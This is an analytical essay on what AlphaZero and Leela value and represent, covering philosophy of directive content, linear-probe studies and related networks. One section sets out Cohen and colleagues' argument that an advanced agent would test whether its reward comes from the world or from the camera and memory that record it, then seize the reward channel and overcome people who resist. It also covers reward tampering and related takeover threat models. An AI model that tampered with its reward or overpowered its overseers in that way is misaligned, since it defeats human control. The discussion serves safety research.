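A good reply to this argument is that AlphaZero's forecast, $v$, may be more like a desire than a prediction. Karvonen's model plays the move it rates most likely, but AlphaZero's search steers towards a high $v$, so the forecast helps bring about the outcome it predicts. If $v$ is more like a desire, the concepts that feed into it help form that desire, and it was a mistake to treat them as neutral information.

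Philosophers distinguish between descriptive and directive content. A representation with descriptive content, such as a map, is about how things are and can be true or false. One with directive content, such as a shopping list, is about what to do, and action can satisfy it or fail to. Butlin (2021), in *Directive Content*, allows that a representation may have either kind or both. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-pullyu Representations*, argued that some representations describe and direct at once, and that these are more primitive than purely descriptive or purely directive ones. On Millikan's account, a purely descriptive representation can affect action only in combination with a directive one.

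AlphaZero's $v$ can plausibly be called both descriptive and directive. It is trained for accuracy, so a $v$ of 0.5 is wrong if such positions lead to losses. The search also uses $v$ to decide which moves to explore. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) says that a directive representation must help bring about an outcome without being tied to any particular behaviour. This excludes a state that only triggers one behaviour, like a nerve cell that makes a muscle contract. A high $v$ for some future position seems to pass this test, because it makes the search favour whichever moves lead there, whether a capture or a quiet retreat.

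The program that plays to lose is a problem for this reading because it has the same $v$ and does the opposite. This suggests that $v$ only describes, and that the direction comes from the line of code that picks the highest value. But this is weaker evidence than it appears, because any directive state directs behavior only through whatever uses it. Thirst wired up backwards, for example, would drive an animal away from water. It seems best to say that $v$ directs as part of AlphaZero and would direct differently, or not at all, in another system, a difference that a probe on the torso can't detect.

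In the talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin discussed what it would take for an AI system to have experiences that feel good or bad. He proposed that an evaluative state must motivate actions towards or away from the thing it evaluates, and perhaps must also track how good or bad that thing is. He considered the value network of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, which evaluates possible future positions and so affects the probability of moves that lead to them. Butlin noted that this happens during play, when the program is not learning and needs no reward signal. Consciousness is a separate condition, and he did not claim that AlphaGo meets it.

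Butlin contrasted this with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games by estimating the value of each action. Those estimates come at the end of the process and directly determine which action the program takes, so he compared them to feelings of motivation. A value network's estimate of a position, such as AlphaZero's $v$, is instead an input to further processing.

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that whether a system as a whole has goals depends on its history. On this view, a system is an agent if it came to produce its outputs because of what they lead to over a whole episode. Reinforcement learners meet this standard, even after their training has stopped. A network that learned by supervised training to copy a reinforcement learner's every move does not, because its training never took account of the consequences of its own outputs, and neither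 does a language model that has only learned to predict text. By this standard, AlphaZero has goals and Karvonen's models do not, though all of them represent the chessboard.

The large Leela transformer that Monroe and colleagues trained is hard to classify. On its own, it resembles the copyist because it learned from another network's games. Inside the Leela engine, however, a search compares the consequences of moves before choosing one, and Butlin accepts that reasoning, as well as learning, can supply the required sensitivity. In another paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems that search forward with a model of their environment are capable of something reasonably called action for reasons. The same network may therefore be part of an agent when the search is running but not when it is off, even though its concepts are the same in both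 cases.

The reply shows that $v$ is more than a passive forecast. But it also has to show what $v$ directs the program towards, and on this point the philosophers don't give the world-based view enough support. In Butlin's account, actions are outputs selected for their contribution to greater reward, and he warns that having a goal in this sense is not the same as having a goal in mind. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) go further in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, arguing that value estimates in reinforcement learning stand for expected reward and that their success depends on how much reward they help to gain, not on how accurately they represent the world.

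*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026), which concerns people and animals, offers a more promising idea for the world-based view. It proposes that a reward signal is evidence about what is valuable, much as the image on the retina is evidence about distance. The mind aims at the value and not at the signal, so pressing a button for more reward would only produce misleading evidence. If $v$ worked this way, it could direct AlphaZero towards winning, and the recorded result would only be evidence of a win. But de Font-Reaulx treats ordinary reinforcement learning as the special case in which a single number both teaches the agent and defines its target. AlphaZero's loss contains such a number, $z$, and no separate quantity that $z$ could be evidence of.

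## The case that chess cannot separate the win from the reward signal

An agent that treats reward as evidence of something valuable has to work out what that thing is. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that such an agent can never rule out that the valuable thing is the delivery of the reward. Suppose people send a large reward because something about the world has pleased them, and the agent must infer what. The agent may conclude that sending the reward pleased them, and no observation can refute this. It would then have a reason to take over the process that delivers the reward.

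Cohen makes an exception for chess because an agent that has only ever seen chessboards would probably never seriously consider that the reward could be separate from the win. But the features of chess that make this unlikely also remove the evidence of which one the agent is pursuing, since both require the same moves.

### The box and the camera

In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with the paper's example of a magic box. The box displays how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The example assumes that this can be measured. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and a computer passes the number to the agent as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world and has to learn how its actions affect the number.

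Two hypotheses fit everything that has happened so far:

- In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box.
- In the proximal model, the reward equals the number that the camera sees.

The names come from the problem of distal content in philosophy, which is the problem of explaining why a thought is about a distant object and not about the nearer events that carry the signal. The proximal model is similar to other hypotheses, such as the hypothesis that reward equals the number sent down a particular wire.

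The agent can test the two models by holding a piece of paper that shows 1 in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, because the program only reads what is in the image. No version of this test can favour the box over the whole delivery process, since every reward reaches the agent through that process. The agent can therefore refute the distal model, but not every proximal one.

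Cohen expects a very advanced agent to run the test and then aim at what the camera sees, provided that the agent would give up little by testing and that several other assumptions hold. The agent must form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do, and understand when a hypothesis is worth testing. It must also have no large inductive bias against the proximal model. It can think the distal model more likely, as long as it doesn't consider the proximal one wildly implausible before seeing evidence. Two last assumptions concern whether the agent could seize control of the camera and overcome the people who tried to stop it.

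### The chess exception in bits

Cohen thinks the bias assumption fails for an agent that has only ever observed chessboards and played chess. *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* compares the two models such an agent would have to choose between. In the distal model, "the world is a chess board" and reward comes from winning. The proximal model takes far more to specify, because in it the world is Earth, a computer there simulates chess games, and reward comes from a memory cell that is supposed to track who won.

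Description length makes the comparison concrete. Let $L$ be the number of bits in the shortest complete statement of a hypothesis, and suppose that the agent gives each hypothesis a prior probability proportional to $2^{-L}$, so that every extra bit halves it. Both models predict the past rewards equally well, so the evidence cancels and

$$\frac{P(\text{distal} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{proximal} \mid \text{data})} = 2^{\,L_{\text{proximal}} - L_{\text{distal}}}$$

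Here are some invented lengths, in bits, for the agent that knows only chess:

| Part of the hypothesis | Distal model | Proximal model |
|---|---|---|
| The rules of chess | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Earth and its computers | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| The source of reward | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 2,050 | 1,002,200 |

The gap is 1,000,150 bits, and the odds in favour of the distal model are a number with more than 300,000 digits.

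An agent whose work requires it to model the physical world already has the million bits and the rules of chess, whichever hypothesis it adopts, so these cancel. Only the last row still matters. Its distal entry is now larger, because specifying "a win" requires picking out one simulated game among everything on Earth. If that takes 190 bits and the memory cell takes 200, the gap is 10 bits and the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favor of the win.

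Those odds still favour the distal model heavily, but they may not be enough to prevent a test. Write $\Delta$ for the gap in bits, $c$ for the cost of the test in reward and $G$ for the extra reward that the agent could collect if the proximal model turned out to be right. When $\Delta$ is more than a few bits, the probability of the proximal model is about $2^{-\Delta}$, so the test pays if

$$2^{-\Delta}\, G > c, \quad\text{or}\quad \Delta < \log_2 (G/c)$$

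If running the test means giving up 1 unit of reward for a possible gain of 100,000, the limit is about 16.6 bits. The agent with a 10-bit gap expects to gain about 98, so it runs the test. Cohen's example of a pointless test, in the Hear This Idea interview, has an agent that cares about only the next five rewards and one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other, which is a gap of about 30 bits.

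Patience makes little difference because the limit grows with the logarithm of what the agent stands to gain. An agent with a thousand times as much to gain would tolerate a gap only 10 bits wider. No realistic gain would lead the chess-only agent to test a hypothesis that is a million bits behind, but for an agent with a detailed model of the world, the gap could easily fall within the limit.

The calculation describes an ideal reasoner that lists hypotheses and weighs them. AlphaZero's network does not do this explicitly, and nobody knows how closely gradient descent follows description length. Even so, the gap is large enough that Cohen's conclusion about chess is hard to avoid, because AlphaZero's training data contain nothing from which the network could learn about computers or memory cells.

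### What AlphaZero can see and change

AlphaZero resembles the box-and-camera setup even less than Cohen's imagined chess agent does. Cohen said in the interview that "optimal control" might be a better name than reinforcement learning for systems like AlphaZero, because they don't have to discover how their environment works. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero's search the exact rules, including those for scoring a finished game. Cohen points out in the essay that an agent doesn't need to model a reward function it already has, and that without such a model, it won't think of the function as something it could change.

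The search reaches some endings by itself. The value head learns from recorded game results, but the network never receives those results as input. The policy head covers 4,672 possible moves, each of which takes a piece from one square to another, with a choice of piece when a pawn promotes. The program sets the probability of illegal moves to zero, so AlphaZero can act only by making legal moves.

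*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyzes such cases using a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it can influence. An agent can gain reward by changing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to the reward. In chess, the move influences the position, and the position influences the recorded result. The code that turns a final position into a result also influences the record, but no arrow runs from a move to that code, so AlphaZero has no means of tampering with it and therefore no reason to.

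The diagram is reliable only if its arrows are correct. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of ordinary moves. If a chess program had a similar flaw, its designers' diagram would be missing an arrow. AlphaZero's network could not infer the flaw from the board, though during training AlphaZero might in principle find moves that exploited it by chance.

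Without such a flaw, the two models of reward give every position the same value. The value head learns the average reward that follows from each position $s$. In the distal model, this is $P(\text{win} \mid s) - P(\text{loss} \mid s)$. In the proximal model, it is the average number the computer will store, which is the same if the computer always stores the right result. Training towards either reward would produce the same parameters and the same games, so neither probing AlphaZero nor studying its play could reveal which one it was pursuing.

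### Where the record and the board come apart

The result the computer stores sometimes differs from the result under the rules of chess. If these differences were large enough, they might separate the two models after all.

Resignation is the most common exception, since McGrath and colleagues allowed it in 80 per cent of their self-play games once a player's expected score fell to 5 per cent. In AlphaZero's match against Stockfish, AlphaZero was set to resign at the same 5 per cent, and Stockfish after ten consecutive moves at nine pawns behind.

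In self-play, resignation allows the network's estimate to influence the record that later trains it. Take a position that the network rates as lost, with $v$ at or below −0.9. If the program resigns there in 80 per cent of games, and the remaining games have an average result of $m$, the average recorded result is

$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times m$$

If the position is a draw, $m = 0$ and the recorded average is −0.8, which pulls $v$ above the threshold. The program then stops resigning, and later records show the draw. If the position is bad but not hopeless, with $m = -0.6$, the recorded average is −0.92, so $v$ stays below the threshold and the program keeps resigning. In that case the network correctly learns the recorded results but undervalues the position. This calculation assumes that the network learns each position separately. In practice, learning from similar positions or the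 search itself might correct the mistake.

Developers try to limit these errors. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a system that also exempts 20 per cent of its games from resignation. It uses these games to set the resignation threshold, with a target of at most 2.5 per cent for mistaken resignations of won or drawn games.

Long games are another exception. McGrath and colleagues stopped games at 512 plies, or 256 moves by each side, and Silver and colleagues recorded overlong games as draws. A player with an extra queen could therefore get a draw from a position that any beginner could win. The network receives the total move count as an input, so it could learn to lower its estimate for that player as the limit approached. Very few games last that long, so the effect is small.

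Leela's developers have gone further and changed results after games ended. They use endgame tablebases, databases that give the outcome under perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. *TB Rescoring* (killrducky, 2018) describes the method as an experiment to make the value head more accurate, tried in a training run called test30. Volunteers' computers generated games without using the tablebases. The project's server then found the first position with five or fewer pieces that came directly after a capture or a pawn move, and assigned its tablebase result to every position up to that point. It repeated this for the positions leading up to each later position of that kind.

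One game can therefore have several results. If White reaches a won ending on move 60, throws the win away, and then captures a pawn on move 75 to reach a drawn ending, the positions up to move 60 count as wins and those from there to move 75 count as draws. The practice continued after the experiment. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lc0* lists a revision, from around version 0.32, that made the rescoring code available to other programs.

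Rescoring can even change which moves look best. Imagine that Leela can simplify into an ending with king, bishop and knight against a lone king. The tables score it as a win, but the checkmate is difficult, and suppose Leela manages it in only 60 per cent of games and draws the rest. Leela could instead keep more pieces on the board, without reaching the tables, and win 80 per cent of games with the rest drawn. Trained on what actually happened, the value head would rate the choices 0.6 and 0.8. Trained on corrected results, it would rate them 1.0 and 0.8, and the engine would lean towards the choice that leads to fewer checkmates. (The percentages are invented, and the conflict would disappear once Leela learned to play the ending properly.)

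The recorded result therefore sometimes differs from what happened on the board, and when it does, training pulls $v$ towards the recorded result. This counts against any claim that AlphaZero or Leela values checkmate as such. But it barely supports the proximal model, because a slightly different rule about the game explains every exception. A chess-only agent could suppose that reward comes from checkmate or from reaching a position where the opponent is nearly lost, that some endings count as wins in themselves, and that very long games count as draws. Each clause might take a few dozen bits to specify, compared with a million for Earth and its computers, so the exceptions would lead the agent to revise its idea of winning long before it considered memory cells.

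### Objections to the bias assumption

Chess matters to the wider dispute mainly as an exception, so its importance depends largely on how many other agents are exceptions too. Cohen expects few. In the essay, Cohen considers extremely advanced agents whose developers have not tried to avoid the problem, and gives estimates deliberately skewed towards optimism. These are a 25 per cent chance that the bias assumption fails for at least 35 per cent of such agents, and a 3 per cent chance that it fails for at least 90 per cent.

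AI can do valuable work in small worlds, which is one reason to expect more exceptions. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes and AlphaTensor searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, and neither needs a model of Earth. Cohen replies that people had to identify those problems first. An AI strong enough to be dangerous could find such problems better than people can, so its operators would gain little by confining it to one problem. Cohen also expects developers to build agents on top of pretrained models of the world, which would supply the million bits in advance. Language models support this expectation, since they are trained on text about computers and reward before their reinforcement learning begins, a point Turner later stressed. The prediction about operators is less certain, because they might keep an agent in a small world to avoid reward tampering.

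Developers could also try to create the bias on purpose. One of the interviewers suggested occasionally covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that this would require a signal, such as a button. The agent could then hypothesize that reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button, which fits just as well. This makes the proximal model slightly longer, and Cohen allowed that enough such additions might lead the agent to dismiss it. In the example above, another seven bits would stop the test. The gap would have to grow by only 10 bits for each thousandfold increase in what the agent could gain, so the idea deserves more attention than it got in the interview.

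Another objection is based on how trained networks behave now. An agent that learns to collect a star in a video game, where the star is always on the right, may keep running to the right after the star has moved. Its experience fit two hypotheses, and it settled on one. An agent might settle on the distal model in the same way and never consider the alternative. Cohen replies that an agent that can still see its reward ought to try one hypothesis and correct itself if that hypothesis fails, and that agents unable to do this will be less capable. The essay similarly argues that an agent that rejected the proximal model without evidence would probably reject many other reasonable hypotheses too, which would make it less competent in general.

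The reply about dogmatism is the weakest of these. An agent could be closed-minded about the source of its reward and open-minded about everything else, especially if its training had discouraged only interference with the reward. But the star example is only somewhat reassuring, because an agent that settles on a hypothesis without weighing the alternatives could just as well settle on the proximal one.

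The interviewers also raised evolution, which selected people for their number of descendants but produced people who mostly aim at other things. Cohen considers evolution a slow optimiser that works only from lives people have actually lived. It has had no time to adapt human desires to sperm banks, for instance. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could test an agent in imagined situations, including ones where the usual route to reward no longer works, and correct it before they arose. This requires a model that covers those situations. AlphaZero's model covers only chess, so its training could never include a simulated game in which the stored result could be tampered with.

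### What this view grants to the other two

Cohen concedes to Turner's side that a chess program can collect reward without aiming at it. In the interview, Cohen goes further and says that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" mean the same thing when the agent is certain of the distal model. Cohen prefers the first wording because it draws attention to the enormous bias that such certainty requires. The two sides disagree about the step from AlphaZero to agents that know what a computer is, for which the bias may be a few bits instead of a million.

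Some hold that the concepts only show what predicts winning. If Cohen is right, they are correct that finding material or king safety in the torso gives no evidence about motive. Watching such a program play would be no more informative, as long as its moves can affect the record only through the game.

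## What linear probes found inside the networks

All three views assume that the networks contain human chess concepts. The main evidence comes from McGrath and colleagues, who looked for 209 concepts at every layer of AlphaZero's torso and at many stages of its training. They recovered some concepts very well and others hardly at all, and they acknowledged the limits of what a successful probe can prove.

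### From a chess position to a probe score

Each concept assigns a number to a position. Some concepts are binary, such as the bishop pair, which is 1 if the side to move has one bishop on light squares and another on dark squares, and 0 otherwise. Others vary by degree. King safety, for example, depends on several factors, including which enemy pieces attack the squares around the king and how many pawns shelter it.

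The chess program Stockfish 8 supplied 93 of the concepts. These are versions of 13 basic terms, such as material, mobility, threats and the total evaluation, for different sides and phases of the game. Stockfish 8, an old version, was chosen because chess writers had already compared its judgement with AlphaZero's in detail. It was also convenient because, as Sandmann and colleagues explain, Stockfish relied on a handwritten evaluation until 2020, when version 12 made a neural network its main evaluation. They use the same terms to study Leela, and treat them as readable descriptions of a position rather than as the truth about who is better.

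McGrath and colleagues programmed the other 116 concepts themselves. Most are narrower, such as whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once, or how many passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop) a side has.

McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 human games at random from the ChessBase archive and removed duplicate positions. They then sampled 100,000 positions to train the probes, 30,000 to tune them and 30,000 to test them. For yes-or-no concepts they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which left less training data for rare concepts, though never fewer than 50,363 positions. They used the same positions for every checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training), so any change in a probe's score had to come from a change in the network.

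Next they ran each position through the network and recorded the 16,384 activations at the end of each layer. For each combination of concept, layer and checkpoint, they fitted a separate probe:

$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of activations, $\mathbf{w}$ contains one weight for each of them and $b$ is a constant. If $c_n$ is the true value of the concept in position $n$, fitting the probe means finding the $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ that minimise

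$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(g(\mathbf{z}_n) - c_n\big)^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1 + \lambda|b|$$

The first term is the average squared error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, multiplied by $\lambda$, which was 0.003, 0.006 or 0.01 for concepts with a continuous scale. This penalty drives most weights to exactly zero, so the probe uses only a small share of the activations. For yes-or-no concepts, a sigmoid function turns the weighted sum of activations into a probability.

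The score for a continuous concept is the $r^2$ on the test positions:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m \big(c_m - g(\mathbf{z}_m)\big)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average value of the concept. Suppose a probe for material difference has kept only two activations and computes $2z_1 - z_2$. Four invented test positions might look like this:

| Position | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Probe's output | True difference |
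|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0.0 | 2.0 | −2 | −4 |

The squared errors are 1, 0, 1 and 4, which add up to 6. The true values average zero, so always guessing the average would give squared errors of 9, 1, 0 and 16, or 26 in total. The score is therefore $1 - 6/26$, or about 0.77.

For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, so random guessing scores 0 and 90 per cent accuracy scores 0.8.

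### What the baselines rule out

A high score wouldn't by itself show that AlphaZero had learned anything, because the input already gives the location of every piece and a probe might just add them up. McGrath and colleagues therefore fitted the same kind of probe to the raw input. If a concept scores 0.1 there and 0.8 at layer 10, the layers in between must have computed part of it.

Those layers add no information, because the input position already determines any concept that depends only on the position, and each layer can only pass on or lose what it receives. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an encrypted image, which contains as much information as the original but is much harder to understand. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of a layer's activations, so a rise in $r^2$ measures how much more of the concept can be recovered that way.

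Untrained networks provide another baseline. A network with random parameters still mixes its input into thousands of new combinations, and a few of these may help a probe by luck. The effect can be large, as in Karvonen's untrained language models, where probes classified about three quarters of the squares correctly. In AlphaZero, the scores for many concepts were low at every layer before training, so their later rise must be due to training.

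The comparison with the untrained network also controls for a small flaw in the sampling. McGrath and colleagues sampled positions rather than whole games, so a test position could come from the same game as a training position. If that made the test easier, it would have done so for the untrained network too.

Finally, they replaced the concept with random numbers, and the probes scored zero everywhere. This is the easiest check to pass, because no probe can predict a random number for a position it has never seen, but it helps catch mistakes such as test data leaking into training. A probe that fit its training positions too closely would also tend to score below zero, so the result suggests that the penalty worked.

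### Results by layer and checkpoint

The probes did surprisingly well on Stockfish's total score, which combines all its other terms. In networks saved at 64,000 training steps or later, $r^2$ was above 0.75 after ten layers. At 0.75, a probe's typical error is half what it would be if it always guessed the average.

The score for this concept was very low early in training, began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000. Scores for many other concepts similarly stayed low until around 32,000 steps and then rose quickly. Within the trained network, scores typically rose over the early layers and stayed level beyond layer 10, although a few, including the one for Stockfish's material term, fell in the late layers. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the later layers are either selecting moves or computing things outside the list of concepts tested.

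The network's play improved over the same period. In a hundred games, the 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step version every time. The 64,000-step version beat the 32,000-step version 79 times, with 20 draws and one loss. Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the study, looked through samples of these games before seeing the other results. He thought that the 16,000-step version had a crude grasp of material, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. This is one expert's impression, but it fits the probe results, which also indicate that the network learned a lot of basic chess in a short stretch of training.

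The probes could barely recover some concepts. The number of a side's pawns on squares of the same colour as its only bishop, for example, scored low even at its best. A few other concepts stayed near zero at every layer and checkpoint. A disproportionate number of the failures involved pawns. Some concepts, by contrast, scored highly throughout, even on the raw input, so they provide no evidence of learning.

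McGrath and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second AlphaZero network, trained from a different random start, and got matching results. The concepts are therefore not an accident of one training run. The match is only weak evidence that different learners converge on the same abstractions, because the two networks had the same design and training procedure.

The networks' choices of move were less consistent. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two main replies, a knight move and a pawn move, which experts consider about equally good. In four training runs, the policy head gave the knight move probabilities of 93, 89, 8 and 6 per cent, strongly favouring the pawn move in the last two. Networks with very similar concepts can thus have opposite preferences, at least when the options are about equally good.

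AlphaZero's first moves also became less varied with training, while those of human players became more varied over time. AlphaZero started with almost equal probabilities for each of White's first moves. Entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, then fell from 4.32 bits to an average of 2.86. In recorded human games, it rose from 0.33 bits before 1800, when almost everyone pushed the king's pawn, to 1.87 at the end of the twentieth century. McGrath and colleagues don't know why the trends differ, but part of the reason may be that the archive mostly records fairly expert players, whereas AlphaZero's games include those it played as a beginner.

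### Sparsity, confounders and control tasks

The penalty on large weights makes the probes easier to trust when they succeed, but harder to interpret when they fail. Imagine a concept with a variance of 1 that equals a sum of equally weighted, independent activations, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. In this simple case, the penalty takes $\lambda/2$ off every weight. With $\lambda = 0.1$, which is larger than McGrath and colleagues used for continuous concepts but makes the arithmetic easy, the results are:

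| Activations that carry the concept | True weight of each | Weight after the penalty | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0 |

An unpenalised probe could recover the concept perfectly in every row, but the sparse probe misses it completely in the last row because the information is spread too thinly. This may be why pawn concepts did so badly. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so information about them may be spread over more activations.

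Material is an example of this problem. With textbook piece values, a side's material is a weighted sum of the input grids, and the probes recovered it easily for either side, even from the raw input. The difference between the two sides is also a weighted sum of those grids, so a probe without a sparsity penalty would compute it exactly. But the sparse probes could predict the difference only from the trained network, and they did better in deeper layers. McGrath and colleagues infer that the trained network encodes the difference compactly. The rising score therefore reflects training gathering an easily computed quantity into fewer activations.

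Sparse probes may also have trouble with features that can appear on any square. If the network marks a weak pawn by raising an activation on that pawn's square, a sparse probe may keep weights only for the squares where weak pawns are most common and miss weak pawns elsewhere.

Low scores are also ambiguous when a concept involves judgement. Stockfish's threats term reflects both which threats are on the board and how serious Stockfish rates each one. A poor score could mean that AlphaZero doesn't register the threats, or that it weighs them differently. No particular $r^2$ marks a concept as present, and McGrath and colleagues trusted sharp rises in $r^2$ more than any fixed threshold.

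Even a probe with a high score may be detecting something that merely correlates with the concept. In human games, for example, a player with more pieces usually has more available moves, so a probe for mobility could score well by detecting material. Testing it on new positions from the same archive wouldn't reveal the mistake, because mobility and material are correlated there too.

The usual way to test for causation is to change one feature and hold the others fixed, but this is difficult in chess positions. For example, moving a queen off the line where it shields its king from attack also exposes the king to check. Researchers can alter the network's activations instead, but this may put the network in a state that no real position would produce. McGrath and colleagues did neither, and they state that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

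Researchers who probe language models have also long worried that a probe might learn a concept on its own instead of finding it in the network. One safeguard is a control task, in which the probe has to learn arbitrary but consistent labels, such as a random label for each word in the dictionary. A flexible enough probe can memorise these labels and apply them to new sentences. If it does almost as well on the arbitrary labels as on the real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence that the network represents the concept.

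The random numbers in the AlphaZero study are not a control task in this sense, because they follow no rule that a probe could learn. A closer equivalent would be to scramble the weights in Stockfish's formula for king safety and check whether training makes the scrambled version as easy to read from the network as the original. If it did, training would be making all sorts of facts about attacks more accessible, without favoring king safety as people understand it. The comparison with an untrained network can't rule this out. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), which studies AlphaZero in the board game Hex, adds a second set of probes trained on control boards.

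A probe might compute a concept itself rather than find it in the network. This worry is less serious for AlphaZero than for many language models, since a sparse linear probe can do little more than add up a few activations. It could not work out king safety from a list of pieces, but it could combine several related features that the network computes separately and make them look like a single concept.

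Probe results can still support the argument about motives when confounders are present. Because AlphaZero's network receives only chess positions, anything a probe detects instead of king safety must be another fact about the game. The result would therefore still be evidence that the network represents the state of the board. A claim that depends on one particular concept, such as that the program cares about its king, would need better evidence.

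### Leela and other open networks

DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's network, so outsiders can't rerun the original experiments. Hammersborg and Strümke repeated them on Leela in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023). They probed 12 checkpoints from T30, a family of Leela networks with AlphaZero's architecture of 20 convolutional layers. Most of the checkpoints came from early in training. They used eight yes-or-no concepts, including check, doubled pawns, threats to either queen and having more pieces than the opponent, plus a set of random labels.

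For each of these, Hammersborg and Strümke report "a striking similarity" to the results for AlphaZero. This is valuable because the two programs have separate code and learned from separate games. However, the comparison is mostly limited to the shape of the results, because Leela's checkpoints contain varying numbers of games and can't be matched to AlphaZero's training steps to check whether the concepts appear at the same time. The replication also leaves out king safety, mobility and Stockfish's total score, the concepts that require the most judgement. Hammersborg and Strümke had already applied the method to much smaller games in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022), where they probed two agents for four concepts.

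These results may not carry over to Leela's newer transformers, whose layers work differently. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) study one of these transformers without starting from a list of human concepts. They replace the network's internal modules with approximations in which only a few components are active at a time, and examine what those components respond to. In a detailed case study, they find tactical considerations that people could recognise and further experiments could check. This makes it less likely that human concepts show up only because researchers look for them, though a case study can't show how common those concepts are.

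Probes also find concepts in networks trained to imitate people, such as Maia-2, which predicts the moves of human players at a chosen skill level. *Playing Dumb* (2026) probes Maia-2 for 172 concepts at 11 skill settings, using the same positions and labels each time. The probes' accuracy hardly changed between the setting for players rated below 1100 and the one for players rated 2000 or more, whether the concepts concerned king safety, tactical patterns or pawn structure. So Maia-2's layers contain about as much information on the position when it predicts a beginner's blunder as when it predicts an expert's move. These probes don't measure how the network uses that information to produce its prediction.

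The least favourable results come from a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. It did not learn by self-play. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed it for six strategic themes that experts had marked in standard positions. They then tested the same probes on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back rank so that memorised openings are useless. Their most successful method, a sparse vector similar to McGrath and colleagues' probes, gave these accuracies:

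| Theme | Standard chess | Chess960 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 11.1 |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 8.8 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 11.2 |
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 6.8 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 7.1 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 4.3 |

If the classes were balanced, the best of these accuracies would correspond to 0.71 on the scale that McGrath and colleagues used for AlphaZero.

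Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and doesn't understand the concepts, but their evidence is weak. They describe the drop on Chess960 positions as 10 to 20 per cent, but across all three of their methods it ranges from about 1.5 to 12 percentage points. The Chess960 set has only 40 positions per theme, so each figure has a margin of error of several points. A probe trained on standard positions might also fail on shuffled ones because the probe, not the network, relied on familiar patterns.

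The most flexible probe Lomasov and colleagues used, a small neural network that could read every activation in a layer, did worst, with accuracies between 57 and 67 per cent on standard chess. With enough examples, it should have done at least as well as the simpler probes. McGrath and colleagues had at least 50,000 training positions for each concept, while the collection of standard positions that Lomasov and colleagues drew on contains 1,500. This is another sign that their results may reflect the small dataset more than how the network plays.

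### Concepts that people did not have

A probe can find only concepts that researchers have already defined. McGrath and colleagues also tried a method that splits activations into recurring patterns without labels, but they couldn't explain most of the patterns it found in the later layers. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked there for concepts that human players lack.

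They started from AlphaZero's tree search, which prefers one line of play from a position and rejects others. Write $\mathbf{z}^+_t$ for the activations $t$ moves into the preferred line, and $\mathbf{z}^-_t$ for those $t$ moves into an inferior one. Schut and colleagues looked for the vector $\mathbf{v}$ with the smallest $\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1$ that satisfies

$$\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^+_t \ge \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^-_t \quad \text{for every } t$$

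leaving aside the trivial answer in which $\mathbf{v}$ is all zeros. Such a vector stands for something that the preferred plan has more of at every step, such as active pieces. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. To find advanced ideas, they used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

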